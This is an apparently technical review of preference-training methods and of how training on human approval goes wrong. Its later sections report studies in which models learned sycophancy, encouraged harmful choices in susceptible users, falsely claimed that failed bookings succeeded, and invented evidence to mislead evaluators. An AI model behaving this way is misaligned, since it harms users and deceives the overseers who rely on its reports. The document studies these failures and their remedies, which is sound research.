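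A model trained on ratings gives scores that are meaningful on their own, a practical advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. A model trained on HelpSteer2's ratings gives scores between about 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3. The best comparison-trained model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which are meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

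### What happens when researchers split the pairs?

KTO's developers reported that it matched or beat DPO on split pairs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, ran an independent test on two open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 3 (7 billion). They trained on preferences from one domain and tested on another as well. In one task, the models learned from people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts and then had to summarise news articles. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred Llama's news summaries to the reference ones, depending on the fine-tuning that came before the preference training:

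| Earlier fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 41.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 58.1% | 51.1% |
| Reddit and news summaries | 68.5% | 55.4% |
| News summaries | 56.8% | 56.4% |

A study reporting only the first row would have favoured KTO, and one reporting only the third would have strongly favoured DPO. The earlier fine-tuning changed DPO's score by 30 points, more than twice the largest gap between the methods.

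KTO outperformed DPO most clearly on safety. The models trained on answers about cybercrime, and an automatic filter checked their responses to prompts about violence. When OLMo had no earlier fine-tuning, 76.5% of its responses passed after KTO and 58.1% after DPO. When it was first fine-tuned on both topics, the pass rates were 65.0% for KTO and 65.7% for DPO. As on HarmBench, a model can also pass by refusing to answer.

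Code offers a cleaner test, because a program can label each solution as passing or failing. These labels don't depend on a rater's strictness and have almost no noise, so they avoid the problems that make human thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings difficult to learn from. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models with DPO and KTO on the same pool of solutions. In one set of results, the two methods scored within 0.012 of each other on all seven measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

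Gorbatovski and colleagues give the strongest evidence for keeping pairs together. They compared four pairwise losses, including DPO, with four pointwise losses, which score the preferred and rejected outputs separately. They trained all eight on the same comparisons and tuned each over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the pairwise methods won 19.0% to 21.5% of the contests in Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts where an LLM judges the responses, while the pointwise methods won 13.5% to 17.3%. The same gap appeared with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, but it wasn't clear with a 3-billion-parameter model or on the easier summarisation task. They didn't test KTO or BCO, although BCO's loss has the same general form as the pointwise ones.

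Their explanation starts from the average score of all the answers to a prompt. A pairwise loss pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down equally hard, so it doesn't directly shift that average, whereas a pointwise loss can. If the preferred answer has a score of −1 and the rejected one −3, DPO's loss pushes each with strength 0.12. A simple classification loss pushes the preferred answer up with strength 0.73 and the rejected one down with 0.05, mostly because the preferred answer's score is below zero, even though the order is already right. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that such adjustments take up capacity that the model could have used for harder pairs.

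A prompt's average score is also of little use in training a policy. The policy's probabilities for the answers to each prompt must sum to one, so training can't make every answer more likely, even if they are all good. A separate reward model can give every answer a high score, which may be why ratings did well in HelpSteer2-Preference while pointwise losses did badly here.

A developer who already has comparisons therefore has little reason to split them into separate good and bad labels. Results from split pairs can't settle whether to use thumbs ratings that would otherwise go unused, because "good" in a split pair only means better than the other answer. A real thumbs-up also reflects how good the answer is in itself, as well as the user's strictness and habits.

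### When are two methods really the same?

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) sorts 33 training methods with an algorithm that reduces each loss to a standard form, if it has one. Methods with the same form rank outputs identically in the ideal case. Ten of the 33, including DPO, share DPO's form. Among them are rDPO and cDPO (a version of label smoothing), which were designed for noisy labels. KTO and BCO have no standard form, because the weight they give a pair depends on the outputs in it.

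Two methods can rank outputs identically and still produce different policies. Suppose 90% of raters would prefer answer A if nobody made mistakes, and 20% of labels are flipped at random, so that 74% of the recorded labels favor A. DPO fits the 74% and rDPO fits the original 90%. Both put A first, but the log-odds gap is 1.05 for DPO and 2.20 for rDPO. Halving DPO's $\beta$ would move the policy about as far as rDPO does. No single $\beta$ copies rDPO exactly, because the ratio between the two gaps is 2.1 for this pair but 1.7 for a 60:40 pair. Still, comparing the methods at the same $\beta$ largely means comparing two strengths of training.

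The same caution applies to the filtering methods, because extra rounds act like a lower KL coefficient. Comparing five rounds with RLHF at an arbitrary $\beta$ therefore doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of training.

DPO rewrites the RLHF objective, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes, so with unlimited data and perfect optimisation the two should lead to the same policy. In practice they often differ, partly because RLHF can score new outputs as the policy changes. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the best of three versions of DPO scored 41.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 43.8% for PPO and 57.6% for REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm. But the reward model used for PPO and REINFORCE was trained on ratings as well as comparisons, while DPO used only the comparisons, so the results don't separate the effect of the algorithm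 from that of the extra data.

Karouzos and colleagues found a different pattern. On Reddit summaries, DPO reached 89.9% and GRPO, which trains on fresh outputs, reached 62.6%. On news articles they were nearly level, at 58.1% and 58.8%. DPO's lead therefore depended on testing the model on the kind of text that the raters saw.

How a developer builds the pairs matters as well. Often a model writes $N$ answers, a rater picks the best, and the developer pairs it with a weaker one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs. If the rejected answer is an independent draw from the same model and each particular answer is rare, their result reduces to

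$$r(y) \approx (N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant},$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of the model's answers that are no better than $y$. Take one answer at the 90th percentile and another at the median. Their rewards differ by 0.59 when $N$ is 2 and by 4.1 when $N$ is 8. The raters' taste is the same in both cases, but the learned gap is seven times as large, which has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by seven.

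A larger $N$ also leaves fewer comparisons between middling answers. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small $N$ when generating answers is the bottleneck. Two teams that report DPO results may have trained on very different rewards.

### Can a weak model's labels replace people's?

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, compared sources of labels while keeping the method fixed. They split about 100,000 human comparisons from HH-RLHF into two halves. A very small language model, with 125 million parameters, learned from the first half and then labelled the second. Larger models trained with DPO on the second half, using either its labels or the original human ones. A separate reward model, which Tao and Li call the gold reward, scored the results:

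| Size of the trained model | Weak model's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| 2.7 billion | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| 13 billion | 6.91 | 6.69 |

GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts and preferred the two kinds of model about equally often, even though the small model had agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of the pairs.

One explanation is that the small model can't reproduce every rater's careless mistakes, so its labels follow the patterns that many raters share, much as a latent-variable method's would. When the small model and the human chose differently, the small model's choice had the higher gold reward 44.3% of the time. But smoothing out mistakes this way would also remove minority preferences, because it doesn't distinguish the two.

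The gold reward may also be a coarse measure. Tao and Li trained one model only on pairs where the small model contradicted the human raters, so every label was wrong by the raters' standard. Its reward still rose by 1.79 over the untrained model, compared with 2.61 for the model trained on the full set of weak labels. About two thirds of the improvement therefore didn't require labels that agreed with the raters. Much of it probably came from the ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue before DPO.

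The process still relied on people, since the small model learned from about 50,000 human comparisons. When people labelled one sixteenth of the data, or about 6,000 comparisons, weak labels on the rest gave a reward of 4.31, and human labels on the same pairs gave 4.37. That would save a lot of rater time. However, the human-labelled model's score rose from 4.37 to 4.74 when its training set shrank slightly, from fifteen sixteenths of the data to seven eighths. This makes a difference of 0.2 hard to trust in any single comparison, though the weak labels' lead at all four model sizes is less likely to be chance.

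### Which method suits which feedback?

The table compares each kind of weak or partial feedback with ordinary preference-based training. The last two columns are inferences from each method's assumptions and test results, since nobody has measured the exact point at which one approach starts to outperform the other. "No direct comparison" means the studies named in that row didn't make one, although others may have.

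| Feedback | Data needed | Key assumption | Best evidence against preference-based training | The alternative wins when | Ordinary comparisons win when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons | Comparisons, ideally with a record of who made each | Surprising choices are mostly errors | RE-PO beat DPO by 3 to 7 points in its developers' tests; no direct comparison by outsiders | Errors are common and the starting policy is mostly right | Raters sincerely disagree, or a minority knows better |
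| Unpaired ratings | Scores or thumbs on single outputs | Raters share a scale, or the developer can correct for strictness | Ratings 93.0, weighted comparisons 92.7 (Wang and colleagues); KTO ahead of DPO in some setups and behind in others (Karouzos and colleagues) | Users see one answer at a time, or the developer needs to know whether an answer is good enough | Pairs already exist, or strict and lenient raters see different answers |
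| One-sided feedback | Mostly likes or mostly dislikes, and a reference model | Raters approve of whatever they don't reject, or the reverse | KTO matched DPO with up to 90% fewer approved outputs in its developers' test; no direct comparison with one side missing entirely | The other side is impossible to collect | The app can show two answers and ask for a choice |
| Silence | A log of every answer shown, and some direct ratings to set the scale | The developer can estimate how often users act on an answer they like | No direct comparison; ImplicitRM's main tests compared different ways of reading silence | Logs are plentiful and habits of clicking or copying are well understood | Those habits differ between kinds of answer in unknown ways |
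| Comments | Comments or replies, and a language model that can interpret them | The model understands the complaint, and other users would share it | No direct comparison at equal rater time; Scheurer and colleagues got their best result by using both | The fault is specific and the model wouldn't find the remedy alone | Raters have little time, or complaints reflect one person's needs |

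## What goes wrong when a model is trained to win approval?

The methods in this report train models to produce outputs that people are more likely to approve of. Approval can differ from quality because people's judgments contain random and systematic errors. Random errors, such as misclicks, average out over enough judgments, but systematic errors, such as a shared liking for flattery, remain and compound as training continues.

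Suppose a developer has 1,000 equally good answers, each of which half of all raters would approve, and picks the one with the highest recorded approval. With 25 raters per answer, the winner's recorded approval will be around 80% by luck alone. With 2,500 raters per answer, it will be about 53%, so collecting more ratings removes nearly all of the error from luck. Now suppose that some answers flatter the user more than others, so their true approval rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Even with unlimited raters, the winner will have about 82% approval despite being no better than the other answers.

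Answers usually differ in quality too. If quality and flattery affect approval independently, each along a bell curve with standard deviations $q$ and $b$, the share of the winner's lead that reflects real quality is on average

$$\frac{q^2}{q^2+b^2}.$$

When quality varies twice as much as flattery, 80% of the lead in approval comes from quality, so training on an imperfect signal can still do a lot of good. It does harm when quality and flattery conflict, for example when the model can please a tenant most quickly by not mentioning that she has misread her lease. And once the model's answers are as good as it can make them, it can gain more approval only through raters' errors.

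### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. A sycophantic model agrees with users and flatters them even when disagreement would serve them better. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

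The update combined several changes, including fresher data, new ways of using memory and user feedback, and an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Neither of its two accounts reports a test that removed only the thumbs data, so the size of that data's effect is unknown.

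Changes that are harmless individually can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal takes 0.2 off the reward for a flattering answer and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings add 0.6. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the net reward for flattery is $0.8w-0.2$. Raising $w$ from 0 to 0.15 leaves the net reward at −0.08. Raising it again to 0.3 brings the net reward to +0.04, and training starts to favour flattery.

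OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, but none of those it required before a launch measured sycophancy. It also tested the update with a small number of users, comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and usage with results for the old version. These users seemed to like the update, but the trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal, so flattery would have improved the trial results as well as the reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions.

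Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Do people give lower ratings to better help?

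Training a model to win approval can exploit any gap between approval and quality. Two experiments from 2026 measured this gap without training a model on the ratings.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and a fourth had no special instructions. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version and rated it on five-point scales:

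| Version | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

People rated the accurate version lower than each of the others, by about 0.7 to 0.8 points for respect and about 0.5 to 0.6 points for satisfaction. They approved of the strongly sycophantic version no more than they did the one without special instructions. Approval seems to level off, perhaps because the ordinary model was already quite sycophantic.

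The accuracy test and the conversations used different questions, so the participants didn't knowingly choose wrong answers. The instructions also changed the model's tone, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked how the model did it. If they disliked the tone, a politer model could be both accurate and popular.

In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) studied a writing assistant at Microsoft Research. They had 297 people write workplace briefs with GPT-5.3. For the first brief, about half used an interface that asked about their goals and readers, then helped them divide up the task, while the rest used an ordinary chat window with the same model.

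The planning interface improved the briefs but lowered writers' ratings of the AI assistant. An LLM judge scored the briefs 0.09 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4, a small gain of about 0.3 standard deviations. People who rated a sample of the briefs found a larger gain of 0.44, though they saw the headings and layout, which the judge did not. Yet the writers rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale.

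A lower rating may be reasonable. The planning group spent 28 minutes on the first brief and the other group 16, and someone in a hurry might prefer a slightly worse brief finished sooner. But each writer used only one version for that brief and couldn't see what the extra effort had achieved. A developer who kept the interface with the higher helpfulness rating would drop the one that produced better work.

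### Training on users who are easy to please

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a model trained on approval from simulated users. The researchers started with Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters that already had safety training. In each round it talked to users played by other LLMs, which reacted with the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers updated it with KTO. There were four kinds of conversation:

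- Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, asked for support. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The model learned to claim success or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- Users asked about politics in a way that revealed their views. The model learned to agree, however extreme the views were.

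The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage only them, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

A model can please both ordinary and susceptible users by giving them different advice. Suppose ordinary users approve of good advice 80% of the time and of harmful advice 10% of the time, while the susceptible 2% approve of good advice 30% of the time and of harmful advice 90% of the time. Giving everyone good advice earns 79.0% approval, and giving everyone harmful advice earns 11.6%. Giving harmful advice only to susceptible users, and good advice to the rest, earns 80.2%. The overall gain is only 1.2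 percentage points, but approval triples in conversations with susceptible users, which is enough to train the model to target them.

Harmful behavior toward a small group of users is also hard to detect with general tests. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. A similar model, when made to write out its reasoning, almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user.

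Simulated users may reward behaviour that few real people would. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that the 2% result only requires a few such people to exist. Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. All the models tested are small by today's standards. Preliminary tests with a variant of filtering and fine-tuning gave similar results to KTO, which suggests that the problem comes from the feedback rather than the algorithm.

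Paid annotators are harder to target this way, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. It can still learn to exploit mistakes that most annotators make.

### Did RLHF teach a model to mislead its judges?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with people. They trained models either to answer questions about long stories, by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it, or to write short programs. For the stories, they used two reward models in turn, one fitted to judgements of such arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, which stood in for people who check code with a few simple cases. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

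| | Stories, specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become lazier.

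However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found a serious flaw, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models never received the story. The model in training received only the story's first 482 tokens, out of about 5,000 on average, and in 86% to 88% of cases these didn't contain enough to determine the answer. Neither could learn which answers were correct, so training could only make the arguments sound better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

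They then repeated the general-reward experiment with full stories, the newer Llama 3.1 and written-out reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the new model but truncated stories, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, so access to the full story explains most of the improvement.

The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids, which the reward models lacked. Their test covers only one of the three settings, and they didn't repeat the human evaluation. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but nobody has fixed this and rerun that part. So the original result is good evidence that training against a badly informed reward can produce persuasive errors, but only weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does so.

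### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a careful rater can reward the wrong thing if she sees only part of what a model did. Lang and colleagues analysed this problem in 2024 in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the rater forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, then judges the value she expects. For any policy, averaged over its outputs,

$$\text{apparent value} = \text{true value} + \text{overestimate} - \text{underestimate}.$$

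Suppose training finds a policy that looks to raters at least as good as the best one but is really worse. Raters must then overestimate this policy more than the best one, or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. In overjustification, the policy proves its work to the rater using effort that would have gone into the work itself.

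Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to file a subletting request on her landlord's website, and she sees only its final message. A filed request is worth 1 to her. The site fails 30% of the time, and if she hears about the failure she can file by hand, which is worth 0.5 because of the extra effort. In a second case the site always works, but she doesn't fully trust a short message, so she values the filed request at 0.8. A long log of every step convinces her fully, but the time spent reading it takes 0.1 off the value.

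| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Site may fail: reports failures | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Site may fail: always says "filed" | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Site works: says "filed" | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Site works: adds a long log | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Training on her approval selects the second and fourth rows, the worse choice in each case. The simulated users rewarded the second row when they couldn't see failed bookings.

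### Why doesn't a model of the raters correct a shared error?

A developer might hope that a latent-variable model would see through such mistakes, but shared errors look like accuracy to a Dawid-Skene model.

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 answers. Of these, 600 are right and look right, 100 are wrong and look wrong, and 300 are wrong but look right because they cite invented cases. Each rater correctly judges whether an answer looks right 90% of the time, and the raters make errors independently. From their ratings, EM will estimate that 90% of the answers are good and that every rater is 90% accurate. In fact, 60% of the answers are good, and the raters correctly judge whether an answer is good 66% of the time.

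The hidden label that the model correctly recovers is whether an answer looks right to raters. Their votes depend on whether the answer is right only through how it looks, so once the model has inferred how it looks, more votes add no information about whether it is right. A test of fit would not detect this problem, because the raters do make independent errors about appearance.

A richer feedback model can help if the developer knows what the raters could see and how they interpreted it. Lang and colleagues prove that this knowledge is sometimes enough to recover what raters value, but that in other realistic cases the ambiguity remains. The developer has to get this knowledge from outside the votes, for example by having a lawyer check 100 of the answers that look right. She should find about 33 wrong, with a standard error of about 5. Her check would reveal the problem but wouldn't identify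 the other wrong answers, unless something visible, such as a citation, helped to predict them.

### Which remedies have been tested?

Each remedy addresses a different fault, and the evidence for most of them is incomplete:

| Fault | Remedy | Tested in the studies above? |
|---|---|---|
| Raters share an error | A small set of carefully checked judgements | Only with every judgement checked |
| The harm appears after the rating | Delayed outcomes | Not as a training signal |
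| Raters see too little | Better-informed raters | With a reward model, not with people |
| Training finds rare errors | Limits on optimisation | Not on its own |
| One signal rewards flattery | Several signals together | Yes, with mixed results |

**Checked judgements.** Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of apparent correctness. Accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less. This shows what perfect checking could achieve, but a developer who can check everything doesn't need weak feedback. A small checked set also goes out of date as the model changes during training, so the lawyer in the example above would have to keep checking new answers.

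Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper checker than a person, to screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The screening often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the screener was less likely to catch.

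**Delayed outcomes.** A user may approve of advice today and regret it next month. OpenAI has promised to weight long-term satisfaction, but its two posts contain no results. In the writing study, people returned after three days and tried to recall what they had written about. The planning interface had earned lower ratings, but 65% of the people who used it remembered their first topic, compared with 46% of the others. Only 159 people answered both recall questions, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

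Waiting longer to collect feedback doesn't make it safe to train on, though. Satisfaction after a month can also reflect flattery, and a model trained on long conversations has more chances to influence the user. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether manipulation got worse.

**Better-informed raters.** The clearest success here is the full-story experiment, where giving the reward model and the policy the missing text raised accuracy from near random to 72%. The equivalent for human raters would be to show the tenant whether the landlord's website had accepted her request. A short confirmation from the site would be better than a long log, which could encourage the assistant to put its effort into looking good.

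**Limits on optimisation.** The KL penalty restrains every departure from the reference model, good or bad. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers cite invented cases, and raters overrate these answers by 0.1 on the reward scale. Under the exact optimal policy, their share rises to 2.7% when $\beta$ is 0.1 and to 60% when $\beta$ is 0.02. Equally rare answers that really are better by 0.1 get the same increase, so the penalty can't separate improvement from exploitation. Stopping training early has the same drawback. In the simulated-user experiments, the behaviour appeared after only a few rounds, so training would have to stop very early to prevent it.

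Combining several training signals helps only if at least one of them penalises the specific fault strongly enough to outweigh the approval that the fault earns. GPT-4o's training combined many signals, but an update made the model more flattering because new signals weakened the one that discouraged flattery. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into their training, up to 75% of the total, and it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It also improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which made the problem harder to notice.
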